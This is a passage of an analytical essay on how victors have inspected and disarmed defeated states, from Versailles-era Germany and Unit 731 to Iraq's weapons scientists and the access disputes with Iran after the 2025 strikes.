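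Many outsiders turned this uncertainty into claims that the weapons existed. According to the US Department of Defense, an Iraqi general who had defected said in mid-1996 that he believed Saddam had kept some 40 Scud-type missiles. A British government dossier of September 2002, quoted in *Claims and evaluations of Iraq's proscribed weapons*, put the number at up to 20. UNSCOM and UNMOVIC had generally been more careful, using "unaccounted for" to mean that they lacked evidence of what had happened to an item, not that they had evidence that it still existed.

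In a March 2003 statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, Blix noted that Iraq had just supplied the names of many people who had taken part in the secret destruction of 1991. He reasoned that if Iraq knew who they were, it must surely also have records of what they had destroyed.

He was partly right. The Iraq Survey Group's *Resolving the Retained Scud-Variant Missile Question* describes Iraqi papers that list the serial numbers and fates of all 819 missiles, which Iraq had reportedly never shown to the UN. But Iraq seems to have based its official account of the secret destruction on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and other witnesses, not on matching serial numbers, so the account was likely to contain mistakes.

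Iraq's own list accounted for only 816 of the missiles. Confusion between two engines apparently explained one of the other three. For the remaining two, Iraqi officials had seen a warhead and a damaged nozzle among the wreckage in 1992, but could not find either when they checked in 1996. The Iraq Survey Group had the serial numbers, free access to the country and many of the responsible officials in custody, but still judged the accounting for those two missiles incomplete.

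## Knowledge in people: the weapons scientists of defeated states

When UNSCOM blew up the Al Hakam factory in 1996, the people who had made anthrax spores there were still in Iraq. The nuclear inspectors had the same problem. Tucker quotes a senior IAEA official who called Iraq's industrial support for a bomb "devastated". The official acknowledged, however, that the experts and technicians remained and that Iraq could hide blueprints and computer codes. Victors have detained such people, hired them, promised them immunity, barred them from their professions and paid them to do civilian work.

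### Documents and know-how

The sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, call knowledge explicit if people can put it into words or symbols, and so store and copy it. Tacit knowledge has not been written down, and perhaps cannot be. People learn it mainly by working with others who already have it.

The two sociologists gave an example in The Independent from the wartime American bomb project. Its physicists expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work the physicists had underestimated.

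When inspectors destroy a team's equipment, they delay its work until the equipment is replaced, but the team still knows which designs worked and which failed. Tacit knowledge can fade, however, if a team breaks up or stops working. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) counts this loss among the changes that would make nuclear disarmament hard to reverse. Skills with civilian uses last longer. A bacteriologist who makes vaccines, for example, still practices growing bacteria.

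After 1945 the Western Allies had to decide how much German technology they could acquire from documents alone. O'Reagan (2014), in *Science, Technology, and Know-How*, describes a debate over whether microfilmed documents would be enough or whether people needed hands-on training. The Soviet Union relied more on people. According to Mick's *Serving Two Dictators*, it brought about 3,000 German experts to its own laboratories and factories between 1945 and 1947, while the Western Allies took a few hundred.

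American officials called using foreign scientists "exploitation" and keeping them from other countries "denial", according to Hagmann's *Physicists as reparations?* (2023). Victors could also try to stop the defeated state from using its own experts again, or wait for the experts' skills to go out of date.

### Farm Hall

From 3 July 1945 to 3 January 1946 the Allies held ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, according to German History in Documents and Images. Heisenberg and Hahn were among them. Mick writes that Britain wanted to keep them out of Soviet reach. Allied intelligence also wanted to know how much the scientists understood about building a bomb, and secretly recorded their conversations.

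The Farm Hall transcripts have not settled whether the German scientists wanted to build a bomb for Hitler. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) explains that the Allies transcribed only what they thought important, reused the recording discs, and kept most of the text only in English translation. Writers on both sides have found quotations to support their views.

The transcripts show how unreliable an ordinary interview could be. After hearing about the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August, the scientists argued for two days about what they had known and wanted. On 8 August they agreed on a memorandum stating that a bomb had not seemed feasible with the technical means available in Germany. The memorandum differed in some respects from what they had been saying to each other. Anyone who interviewed them later would probably have heard the agreed version.

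The internment succeeded in keeping the ten scientists from the Soviet Union. All of them returned to western Germany, and none worked on the Soviet bomb. But six months of detention could not have kept them away permanently, and the revival of research in the British zone probably did more to keep them in the west.

### Paperclip and the Soviet removals

The United States began recruiting German scientists in July 1945, officially to shorten the war against Japan. The programme was later named Paperclip after the clips on candidates' files. According to a memo released by the CIA, on 17 July 1946 General Joseph McNarney, the American commander in Europe, recommended that the United States stop trying to deny scientists to other countries while leaving them in the American zones, and instead move the militarily important ones abroad with their families. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *SWNCC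 257 File*, a telegram to McNarney, outlines a proposal to use Paperclip to deny scientists to other countries as well as to exploit their knowledge, with up to 1,000 German scientists in the United States at a time.

Hagmann reports that 642 foreign specialists arrived under Paperclip and related programmes between May 1945 and December 1952. He also cites an estimate of about 900 from Germany and Austria. The US National Archives says its files cover more than 1,500 people brought to the United States, but Hagmann found that some of them never left Europe, so there were fewer recruits than files.

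Some recruits were of little immediate use to the American government. Editha Karl-Kroupa, a specialist in radioactive elements, arrived in New York in June 1953. Most government laboratories did not want her or expected delays over her security clearance. While she waited in a hotel under military custody, officials wrote to more than 20 companies, and in January 1954 she started work as an analytical chemist at Monsanto. Her recruitment looks more like an attempt to deny her skills to other countries than to use them. A secret American list of 1949 also named Lise Meitner, Erwin Schrödinger and Wolfgang Pauli, none of whom had worked on German weapons, among Austrians whose return home officials wanted to prevent "at all costs".

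The Soviet Union moved most of its German experts out of Germany in one night. Early on 22 October 1946, according to Air & Space, soldiers appeared at the homes of leading engineers. Mick reports that some 2,300 experts had to board trains with their families. Most had volunteered to work in Soviet-run laboratories in Germany, but few had intended to leave the country. The Soviet engineer Boris Chertok, who had worked with the Germans, thought the move useful, while Sergei Korolev, also a Soviet engineer, saw the Germans as competitors for his own rocket team.

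The rocket specialists helped reconstruct the V-2, but Soviet managers kept them away from building rockets and from most Soviet research. At first the Germans worked hard, hoping to earn their return. By about 1949 many had realised that new ideas only extended their stay, so they did what their contracts required and stopped suggesting anything. Most of the rocket group refused to work on a new anti-aircraft system. The few who agreed went home several years after the others.

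Isolation also made the Germans' knowledge outdated, and the ministries employing them eventually wanted to be rid of them. But the leading scientists had learned too much about recent Soviet work, so the authorities kept them for another one to five years.

The Germans' contribution to the Soviet atomic bomb is disputed. The CIA assessed that they greatly sped up Soviet nuclear research, saving six to twelve months in work on uranium, and freed Soviet scientists to focus on weapons design. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, calls their role controversial and notes that Americans in the 1950s often portrayed Russians as dependent on captured Germans. That prejudice is a reason to treat the CIA's general judgement with some caution.

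### Immunity for Unit 731

The Japanese army's Unit 731, led by the military doctor Shiro Ishii, developed biological weapons near Harbin in occupied Manchuria. Its staff infected prisoners with plague, anthrax and other diseases, and dissected some of them alive. Historians commonly estimate that at least 3,000 people died in its experiments. Japanese forces also spread plague in Chinese cities.

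American biological weapons experts began questioning the unit's members in the autumn of 1945, but for more than a year the Japanese concealed most of the human experiments. In early 1947 the Soviet Union, which had captured some of the staff, asked to question Ishii. That May MacArthur's headquarters told Washington that Ishii would describe the programme in detail if he, his superiors and his subordinates received written immunity. American officials hesitated to put a promise in writing, but they kept the information in intelligence channels and did not prosecute the unit's leaders. They received reports on the experiments and thousands of slides of human tissue.

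That December, an American investigator concluded that the data had cost very little and that scruples about human experiments would have prevented American laboratories from obtaining them. Later historians have questioned how much the data added to an American programme that was already large and well equipped.

The bargain left the members' expertise intact. They stayed in Japan, and several had successful careers in universities, medicine and the drug industry. The bargain also failed to keep everything from the Soviet Union, which tried twelve Japanese servicemen at Khabarovsk in December 1949 and sentenced them to between two and 25 years. American officials dismissed the trial as propaganda, although much of the evidence was true.

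### Questioning scientists in Iraq

Inspectors in Iraq had to question scientists while Iraqi officials listened. According to Tucker, government minders filmed every interview and discouraged plant workers from answering questions. At most sites the inspectors could interview only a few senior engineers and technicians. Some officials who spoke fluent English on other occasions pretended not to understand it and asked for an interpreter.

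UNSCOM still learned a good deal from interviews. Iraq first declared that only ten scientists had worked on its biological programme. UNSCOM noticed top officials and technical staff but no middle managers, and concluded that Iraq was hiding names. It eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had taken part. Its experts questioned the same people repeatedly over several years and confronted them with contradictions, and even well-coached officials sometimes revealed something by accident.

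In November 2002 the Security Council tried to remove the minders from interviews. Resolution 1441 gave UNMOVIC and the IAEA the right to interview anyone in private, inside or outside Iraq, and to help witnesses leave with their families. The inspectors never held an interview abroad. Hans Blix said he would not abduct anyone, and he was still planning to ask for interviews abroad when the invasion cut the inspections short in March 2003.

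A scientist who went abroad might have to leave relatives behind, and would remember that Hussein Kamel was killed within days of returning to Iraq in 1996. A witness abroad who wanted asylum also had a reason to say what the hosts hoped to hear. The engineer who made up the story of the mobile laboratories did so in Germany, where no Iraqi minder could reach him.

### Paying for civilian work

After the invasion, American forces detained and interrogated many scientists. Hunter and Salama's *Iraq's WMD Scientists in the Crossfire* describes the case of Huda Ammash, whom American forces held without charge from May 2003 to December 2005. Rod Barton, a former adviser to the Iraq Survey Group, said she was accused of restarting a biological programme that had not existed. Mohammad al-Izmerly, a chemistry professor, died in American custody. His death certificate gave natural causes, but an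 autopsy requested by his family found that he had died of a blunt injury, most likely a blow to the head.

Charles Duelfer reported that scientists who talked risked revenge from Saddam's supporters and imprisonment by the coalition, so most of those connected with the weapons programmes tried to avoid being found.

In December 2003 the State Department announced a two-year programme of civilian work for Iraqi weapons scientists. *Redirection of Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Experts* (Boucher 2003) describes its goals as keeping the scientists from helping "countries of concern" and using their skills to rebuild Iraq. A new centre in Baghdad would pay stipends and fund projects. Voice of America put the budget at up to $20 million, including $2 million to start. The occupation authority proposed a larger effort, worth $102 million to $113 million over several years, but Hunter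 and Salama found it difficult to trace how much money reached scientists.

The State Department borrowed the idea from an international science centre in Moscow. According to Fox News' *Squirrel expert woos idle brains*, the centre had awarded more than $569 million to over 50,000 former Soviet weapons scientists, or about $11,000 each. The Soviet successor states had not been defeated in war, their governments cooperated in the programme, and most of the scientists could stay at their own institutes. In Iraq, the occupiers offered the scientists jobs after destroying the state that had employed them.

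The programme also reached far fewer people. The Washington Times (2003) reported that the State Department thought "hundreds" of Iraqis might be eligible, while others estimated thousands. United Press International's *120 Iraqi scientists no more make weapons* (2005) reported about 120 participants that January. A leaked State Department cable, *Transition of the Iraq Scientist Engagement Program (ISEP)* (2009), put the total at just over 140 by March 2009. The scientists were supposed to meet, study and work at the Baghdad centre, but staff had used it mainly to hand out monthly stipends. The department planned to close the centre by March 2010 and spend more on training and joint research.

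Violence helps explain the small numbers. David Kay said in October 2003 that one scientist had been killed immediately after talking to his team and another had been shot six times and survived. In September 2005 the higher education ministry counted 146 university professors killed in two years, while an engineering professor put the number at no fewer than 58. Anyone working for an American programme had an additional reason to be afraid, although many victims had no connection with weapons and it was often unclear whether the killers wanted to punish collaborators, take sectarian revenge or collect a ransom.

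Other occupation policies worked against redirection. In May 2003 the occupation authority barred members of the Baath party's top four ranks from public employment. The ban could exclude scientists from state laboratories regardless of what they had done. American planners had also considered converting Iraq's arms industry to civilian production, but the Arms Control Association's *Cooperative Threat Reduction for Conventional Weapons Expertise* reports that the US government abandoned the idea before the invasion.

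It is hard to say how many Iraqi scientists would have sold their skills. John Bolton, then an American under-secretary of state, called them the biggest remaining threat from Iraq's weapons programmes. Kay and another former inspector, Scott Ritter, thought their knowledge was too outdated to interest other countries. The Christian Science Monitor's *A $20 million carrot to keep WMD scientists in Iraq* mentions a report that the former head of the long-range missile programme had fled to Iran. The scientists' skills were also a danger inside Iraq. In January 2015 an air strike killed an Islamic State chemical weapons engineer who, according to the American military, had once worked at Saddam's main chemical weapons plant.

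### Where the aims conflicted

Paperclip denied Germany many of its rocket experts but preserved their skills. Wernher von Braun deliberately kept his German team together in the United States, and with it the tacit knowledge that disarmament was supposed to break up. From 1958 the US Army stationed nuclear-armed Redstone missiles, which his team had developed, in West Germany. Paperclip served the narrow aim of stopping Germany from making such weapons well, but recruiting the experts defeated any broader aim of removing a dangerous capability.

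Denying scientists to rivals could also conflict with rebuilding the defeated country. Werner Kliefoth, a German nuclear physicist, complained in 1947 that Germany could rebuild dismantled factories but could not replace lost scientific talent. Some scientists did return, including Georg Joos, a physicist from the Carl Zeiss optics company.

In Iraq, the redirection programme tried to discourage scientists from emigrating, because other governments might hire them and Iraq needed their skills. The former inspector David Albright argued that the United States should help them leave, because they were in danger at home. Keeping them in Iraq made sense only if somebody could protect them.

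Professional bans let weapons skills fade, but they also give people a reason to leave the country, as British officials feared in Germany. A ban is safer when the people it affects can find other work nearby, as some of Japan's aircraft engineers did on the railways.

### Immunity, coercion and responsibility

The case against immunity for Unit 731 is that the United States gave up justice for thousands of victims in return for data obtained by killing them. Immunity also helped keep the crimes out of public view, which made it easier for Japanese governments to avoid acknowledging them. In the same months of 1947, American judges at Nuremberg were trying German doctors for experiments on prisoners, and that August they sentenced seven defendants to death.

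The officials who favoured the bargain replied that a public trial would reveal useful information to the Soviet Union and that Ishii would not talk without protection. These arguments would have been stronger if the data had been needed to treat victims or find hidden weapons, but they were weak when the purpose was a weapons programme. The Soviet Union already held some of the unit's staff, and prosecutors could have proved murder without publishing how to grow plague.

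Paperclip raised a similar problem. According to the National Security Archive, official policy was to avoid "ardent Nazis", but the programme's director wrote in 1948 that most German scientists had belonged to the party or its affiliates. Membership alone proves little about a person's conduct, since some joined to protect their careers. But Mick notes that Arthur Rudolph, a leading member of von Braun's team, had requested prisoners as slave labour for rocket production. Rudolph worked in the United States for decades and left in 1984 to avoid a legal case over his past. Investigating each scientist before recruitment would have been fairer than accepting or rejecting them all.

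Some weapons scientists had little freedom to refuse. Hussein Shahristani, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, refused to work on a bomb in the late 1970s and spent 11 years in prison, where he was tortured. Ritter argued that Iraqi weapons scientists should be held no more accountable than scientists who did similar work elsewhere, while Kay wanted fair trials for senior Baath officials. These positions are compatible if courts distinguish designing a weapon under threat from ordering its use or experimenting on prisoners.

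Detaining or moving scientists because of what they know is harder to justify, since they may have committed no crime. The best defence is that a short internment can prevent a much greater harm. This fits Farm Hall better than the Soviet removals, which lasted for years and served mainly to build weapons. Coercion was also inefficient. Mick points out that nobody can tell whether a scientist who produces no new ideas is unable or unwilling to, and that Soviet leaders got better results from pay and privileges than from threats.

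Some governments have killed scientists. Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops* counts nearly 100 cases since 1944 in which states captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to stop an adversary's weapons programme. Israel killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. Supporters argue that such attacks remove expertise that is hard to replace and deter others from joining. Critics object that scientists are often civilians, and that an attack may make a government want the bomb more. The argument about lost expertise is strongest for a small programme in which a few people hold most of the tacit knowledge, and weaker for Iran, which may have thousands of other scientists.

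## Did one-sided inspection cause the evasion and the grievance?

In the 1920s, some Germans saw the disarmament terms of Versailles as unjust because they bound only Germany, some resented that injustice, and some cheated out of resentment. But one-sided terms did not have these effects everywhere, and German soldiers and officials had other reasons to cheat. Many people therefore oversimplify when they conclude that Germans cheated and eventually wanted revenge because the Allies had humiliated them with one-sided inspections.

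### How Germans saw the inspectors

Tanner writes that Germans hated the IMCC because it reminded them of their country's weakness. A slogan of the time was "wehrlos, ehrlos" (without defence, without honour). In Tanner's view, the sight of foreign officers who could enter any building prolonged the humiliation. Germans also blamed the inspectors for the economic misery of the early 1920s. This was partly fair, because the IMCC was closing arms factories while several hundred thousand demobilised soldiers looked for work.

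Koch and colleagues likewise report that most of German society rejected the military terms, from political leaders to workers who feared for their jobs. But Germans resented more than the inspectors, because the treaty also took territory, demanded reparations and blamed Germany for the war. When the National Assembly voted to sign in June 1919, none of the provisions it wanted removed concerned arms.

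Nobody can measure how much of the resentment came from inspection, because modern opinion polling did not begin until the 1930s. Election results are a rough substitute, and they do not point to a large separate effect from inspection. In May 1928, about sixteen months after the inspectors left, the Nazis won 2.6 per cent of the vote and the main nationalist party lost almost a third of its share. The Nazis won 18.3 per cent in September 1930 and 37.3 per cent in July 1932, during the Depression. Hitler campaigned against Versailles throughout, and many voters must have remembered the inspectors, but those memories cannot explain why his support rose steeply after 1928.

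One-sided terms caused much less anger in West Germany, whose governments asked for amendments but never turned the discrimination into a national cause. Koch and colleagues adopt the historian Andrew Barros's explanation that Germans disarmed morally as well as materially after 1945. In the 1920s, by contrast, many Germans believed that politicians at home had betrayed an undefeated army. People who do not think they lost a war are unlikely to accept terms based on their defeat, and the belief that the army was undefeated seems to have mattered more than whether the same terms applied to France.

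### Groener's charge

General Wilhelm Groener, the German defence minister from 1928 to 1932, blamed the disarmament terms for paramilitary recruitment as well as resentment. In an April 1933 article in *Foreign Affairs*, summarised by Tanner, he argued that by abolishing conscription the Allies had forced many young Germans into paramilitary organisations, including the Stahlhelm, the Nazis and the Reichsbanner, a mainly Social Democratic group that defended the republic.

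Groener's claim fits poorly with the dates, since veterans founded the Stahlhelm in December 1918 and other volunteer units formed that winter, months before Germany saw the peace terms. According to Koch and colleagues, much of the paramilitary groups' membership was demobilised soldiers, who had already served in an army. Italy was on the winning side and kept conscription, yet its Fascist squads helped Mussolini take power in 1922. Tanner himself traces the spread of armed groups in Germany to the revolutionary turmoil after the war.

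Groener's argument is more plausible for men who came of age in the late 1920s, many of whom the old army would have trained. The limit of 100,000 soldiers also gave German officers a reason to support the irregular groups, which they often saw as a necessary substitute for regular troops. So the treaty probably helped these groups survive, though it did not create them.

### Two conclusions that pull apart

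Tanner concludes that the political side effects of disarming Germany eventually outweighed any gain in security, and acknowledges that this is close to Groener's argument. But Tanner also thinks the peace failed less because the Allies imposed disarmament than because the League's members never disarmed. If that is right, the mistake was to leave disarmament one-sided, and it might have worked that way as a temporary stage.

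The failure of general disarmament came too late to explain how the evasion began. According to Tanner, General von Seeckt was planning secret rearmament as early as 1920, but the disarmament conference did not collapse until 1933. The unkept promise of general disarmament better explains why German moderates found the treaty hard to defend and why many British officials lost the will to enforce it.

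The claim that the harm outweighed the gains is harder to judge, because Tanner does not weigh German frustration against the roughly fifteen years of security that France and Poland had while Germany was too weak to attack them.

Tanner also describes fear as a motive for cheating, and a government that expects an attack may cheat even on terms it considers fair. German leaders believed that the treaty left their country permanently open to armed coercion, and the French occupation of the Ruhr in 1923 gave them good reason to believe this. They saw illegal rearmament as the only answer. According to Koch and colleagues, many historians believe that Germany kept its irregular forces and eastern fortresses because it feared a Polish attack. One historian called this fear "partly genuine and partly fostered by the Army".

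Resentment may have done more to protect the cheats than to motivate them. A small number of officers, officials and company managers hid guns and designed submarines, and some had careers or profits at stake. Most Germans took no part, but many supported the army. Koch and colleagues argue that this support left political leaders who disliked the violations too weak to stop them. In 1926 Reichstag members called Scheidemann a traitor for exposing the officers involved.

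### Comparing the causes

Koch and colleagues wrote their 2018 study for the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American research group. It compares Germany from 1919 to 1935, Iraq from 1991 to 2003, North Korea's nuclear programme and a Soviet radar station. Koch and colleagues advise governments to "verify but still don't trust", and the institute (2026) complains that Washington is typically "loath to call out" its opponents' violations.

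It concludes that governments are more likely to break agreements that others forced on them, and that thoroughly defeated countries may be more willing to accept a victor's demands. Koch and colleagues think the most important factor may have been that Germany, Iraq and North Korea generally cared more about cheating than other governments cared about stopping them. By 1927, for example, Britain and France were tired of enforcing the Treaty of Versailles.

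All four cases involve cheating, which Koch and colleagues acknowledge might skew their results. The sample leaves out forced agreements that countries kept, so it cannot show how often such agreements fail. Koch and colleagues reply that agreements without violations are very rare, and name the demilitarisation of Germany and Japan after 1945 as exceptions. But the victors imposed both, which weakens the claim about forced agreements.

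The Soviet case also shows that equal terms do not prevent cheating. The Soviet Union negotiated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 with the United States, and the treaty's limits bound both countries. It allowed early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building one near Krasnoyarsk, 700 km from the nearest border and pointing the wrong way. Soviet leaders defended the radar for six years before Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy it.

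A fairer comparison includes defeated states that mostly complied.

| Possible cause | Germany after 1919 | Iraq after 1991 | Japan after 1945 | West Germany after 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided terms | Yes | Yes | Yes, until 1952 | Partly: bans on making certain weapons |
| Incomplete defeat | Yes: the Allies had not invaded | Yes: the coalition did not take Baghdad | No | No |
| Surviving regime | Partly: new government, old officer corps | Yes | Partly: emperor and civil service, but no army | No |
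| Fear of attack, with no strong protector | Yes: France and Poland | Yes: Iran and the United States | No: American protection | No: American protection |
| Missing relief | Partly: the inspectors left, but the Allies did not disarm | Yes: sanctions continued | No: the limits ended in 1952 | No: allies eased the limits from 1958 |
| Tired or divided enforcers | Yes | Yes | Yes: Washington soon wanted Japan to rearm | Yes: France and Britain resisted checks on themselves |
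| Serious evasion | Yes | Yes | No | No, though ministers explored a loophole |

All four cases involved one-sided terms to some extent, so those terms alone cannot explain why only interwar Germany and Iraq cheated on a large scale. Tired or divided enforcers cannot explain it alone either, because they made cheating easier for interwar Germany but did not lead West Germany to cheat.

The two countries that cheated had been incompletely defeated and lacked protection from threats they feared, while neither was true of the other two. Because these conditions occur together, the four cases cannot show which mattered more. A lack of relief in return for compliance follows much the same pattern, but it cannot explain how the cheating began, because German officers and Iraqi officials started hiding weapons before they could know whether compliance would be rewarded.

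The survival of the armed forces may matter more than the survival of the government. Germany lost its emperor in 1918 but kept an officer corps that knew where the weapons were and how to hide them. Saddam Hussein kept his security services. Japan kept its emperor, but the occupation dissolved its army and navy. Large-scale evasion needs an organisation to carry it out, and neither Japan nor West Germany had one left from the war that could act independently.

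One-sided inspection may still have made matters worse where a country already had the motive and the means to cheat.

### Do imposed settlements last?

*Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict* (Quackenbush and Venteicher, 2008) studied a related question with a much larger sample. It examined how long peace lasted after 2,973 disputes between pairs of states from 1816 to 2001, in which one state threatened, displayed or used military force against the other. It used survival analysis, which estimates how long something lasts and which conditions make it more likely to end. Settlements imposed by one side were the most stable. Whether a dispute ended in victory, stalemate or some other outcome had no significant effect.

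This result counts against the view that dictated terms generally lead to revenge. But a state can usually dictate terms only if it is much stronger than its opponent, and that strength may also keep the loser from fighting again. Most of the disputes were also far smaller than a world war. Researchers' usual lists of states drop Germany and Japan in 1945 because occupation ended their independence, so the two best-known successes probably contribute little to the result.

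Werner and Yuen (2005) argue in *Making and Keeping Peace* that a ceasefire lasts when neither side expects to get better terms by fighting again. In their data, ceasefires reached under outside pressure were more likely to fail, and those that followed wars with consistent battle results were more likely to last. They think getting the terms right, and keeping them right, may matter more than the rewards and penalties written into an agreement. On this view, Versailles was weak because its terms reflected the balance of power in 1919 and changed little as that balance shifted.

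The type of outside pressure may matter too. In *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, Pechenkina (2020) compared similar ceasefires, begun between 1914 and 2001, with and without such pressure. Peace lasted longer where outsiders had used military pressure and broke down sooner where they had used diplomatic pressure. Economic pressure made no difference in the long run.

Evidence from civil wars is similar. In *Why Peace endures*, Caplan and Hoeffler (2017) combined six case studies with an analysis of 205 periods of peace since 1990. They found that negotiated settlements were more likely to break down than military victories, though they call this only "some indication" and say that statistics do not explain lasting peace well. The comparison is also limited because the loser of a civil war rarely keeps a separate state that could be inspected.

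All these studies measure whether fighting resumed, not whether the loser kept its promises about weapons. Germany broke the disarmament clauses throughout the 1920s without going to war. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that imposing terms usually leads to another war, but they provide little evidence about whether it leads to cheating.

### When access is dangerous

An inspected state may also have a practical reason to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, analyse a bargain between a state that might secretly arm and a rival that monitors it. If the rival catches it cheating, the deal ends and the rival may attack or build up its own forces. The state will not cheat secretly as long as

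δ × R × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] ≥ δ × λ × G − k

Here k is the cost of trying to arm, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in a given period, and G is the value of being newly armed compared with being punished. R is the long-run reward for complying, and τ is the chance that monitoring reveals an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The factor δ, slightly below 1, makes future gains count for less than present ones. The left side is the state's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain.

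Coe and Vaynman set R at its highest possible value, which is everything the two countries save by avoiding an arms race or war. If the reward is smaller, monitoring must be more likely to catch an attempt. For example, if δ is 0.95, λ is 0.1, k is 0.1, G is 5 and R is 1, monitoring needs about a 33 per cent chance of catching an attempt in each period. If the rival offers only half the reward, the required chance rises to about 77 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a victor that withholds sanctions relief needs much more access to be sure of compliance.

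More access also gives the rival information it could use in an attack, such as where leaders sleep or which bases are poorly defended. Beyond a certain point, the rival would do better to attack than to keep the deal, so the inspected state will not agree to that much access. In this model, if inspectors need a 77 per cent chance of detection but the state is safe only when that chance is 50 per cent or lower, no agreement can satisfy both sides, even if nobody feels humiliated.

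Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman point out that the security services that had hidden Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam, so inspecting them exposed how he was protected. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. The CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

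The model explains the disputes over palaces and bodyguard units well. It is less convincing for the early years, when Iraq really was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman also claim that Iraq would have accepted full inspections if there had been no danger of exposure, and that these inspections would have prevented the war. The second claim assumes that proof of disarmament would have satisfied an American government that also wanted Saddam gone. They cite the Iraq Survey Group as evidence that very intrusive searches were feasible, but the group worked under military occupation, after the regime had fallen.

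Evidence from the 1930s helps explain why general disarmament failed. France wanted inspections of armies and air forces, but Britain refused to host them. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level". The minister in charge of the navy referred to the "bareness of the cupboard". British ministers feared that France would realise how little Britain's Locarno guarantee was worth. The United States similarly worried about what Japan might learn of American defences in the Philippines.

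Britain had helped impose on Germany a kind of access it considered too dangerous for itself. The major powers did agree to limit large warships, because a battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, where spies and newspapers could report on it. The powers could not check armies and aircraft this way. So inspections stayed one-sided at least partly because they were risky for the inspected country, as Germans had been complaining.

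Negotiators can sometimes reduce the danger. In talks on medium-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed that inspectors could go anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept this on its own territory. The 1987 treaty allowed less access. At one Soviet missile plant, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman has since argued that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can also make arms control possible.

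Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspectorate as another remedy, provided that both sides trust it and it reports only whether the state is complying. UNSCOM was supposed to be neutral, but American intelligence used the commission's equipment to spy on Iraq.

### Sending soldiers with the inspectors

If a state will not admit inspectors voluntarily, they could arrive with troops. The Carnegie Endowment's *Iraq* (2002), published seven months before the invasion, contains the most detailed plan of this kind. Jessica Mathews, the endowment's president, called it "coercive inspections" and presented it as an alternative to war. Charles Boyd, a retired US Air Force general, worked out the military side.

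Under the plan, the Security Council would create a mostly American force with units from as many other countries as possible. It would station an armoured cavalry regiment on Iraq's border with Jordan, one or two helicopter-borne brigades in eastern Turkey, and at least two more brigades in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. The chief inspector would choose the sites and decide whether soldiers should come along, and the force's commander would decide how many to send. Riot-control units would deal with crowds that blocked the way.

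During an armed inspection, Iraq could not fly aircraft or move ground troops in the surrounding region, and the force could attack any unit that did. Boyd wanted enough aircraft to cover two-thirds of Iraq for up to 24 hours, which meant two or three times as many as were then patrolling the country's no-fly zones. He thought the inspectors could complete disarmament in less than two years.

Under the plan, the United States would also promise not to invade for as long as Iraq complied, although it could still say that it wanted a new government there. Mathews compared this to American policy on Cuba. If Iraq obstructed the inspectors, it would face an invasion. Mathews and Boyd assumed that Saddam would give up his weapons only if he was certain that refusing would end his regime.

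Such a force could have got inspectors into any site in Iraq, but it could not have supplied the missing proof that the weapons were gone. It would also have made Iraq's security fears worse. Boyd wanted it to be small enough not to look like an invasion force but able to become one quickly. Mathews saw the risk and warned Washington not to use the force's access or intelligence for other purposes, but Iraq would have had no way to check whether Washington was complying.

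Governments never tried the plan. The closest thing to a test came in early 2003, when Iraq gave up missiles under threat of invasion but still could not prove that it had disarmed. Koch and colleagues also suggest armed escorts, though they judge the 1998 Anglo-American bombing of Iraq counterproductive. In Germany, the threat to occupy the Ruhr helped the inspectors more than the occupation itself did.

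### Iran after the bombing

Iran is a more recent case in which force and inspection have worked against each other. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and fighting resumed in February 2026. The attackers' demands for access resemble those of victors, but the inspections are not strictly imposed. Nobody has defeated Iran or dictated peace terms to it, and its duty to admit the IAEA comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it joined voluntarily.

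According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three uranium-enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since, or said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of which was close to weapons grade. In November 2026 the IAEA's director told its board that his inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had lost track of the uranium for a year and a half.

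Diplomacy has not yet restored access. On 22 June 2026 the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that Iran would let inspectors return, which he called "a major milestone". The next day Iran's foreign ministry denied having any plans for inspections of the damaged sites, according to Naharnet's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect* (2026). In August Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, demanded an agreed procedure for wartime inspections, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026), a report by the Iranian state television channel PressTV. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for failing to help explain uranium traces at undeclared sites.

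On 29 November, Eslami added the condition that the IAEA first condemn the attacks, according to *Iran demands IAEA condemn US and Israeli strikes before inspections* (Benari, 2026). He said the agency had no right to demand inspections of places that were damaged or might be attacked again. He also said Iran had built sites underground to protect them from bombing, not to hide them from inspectors.

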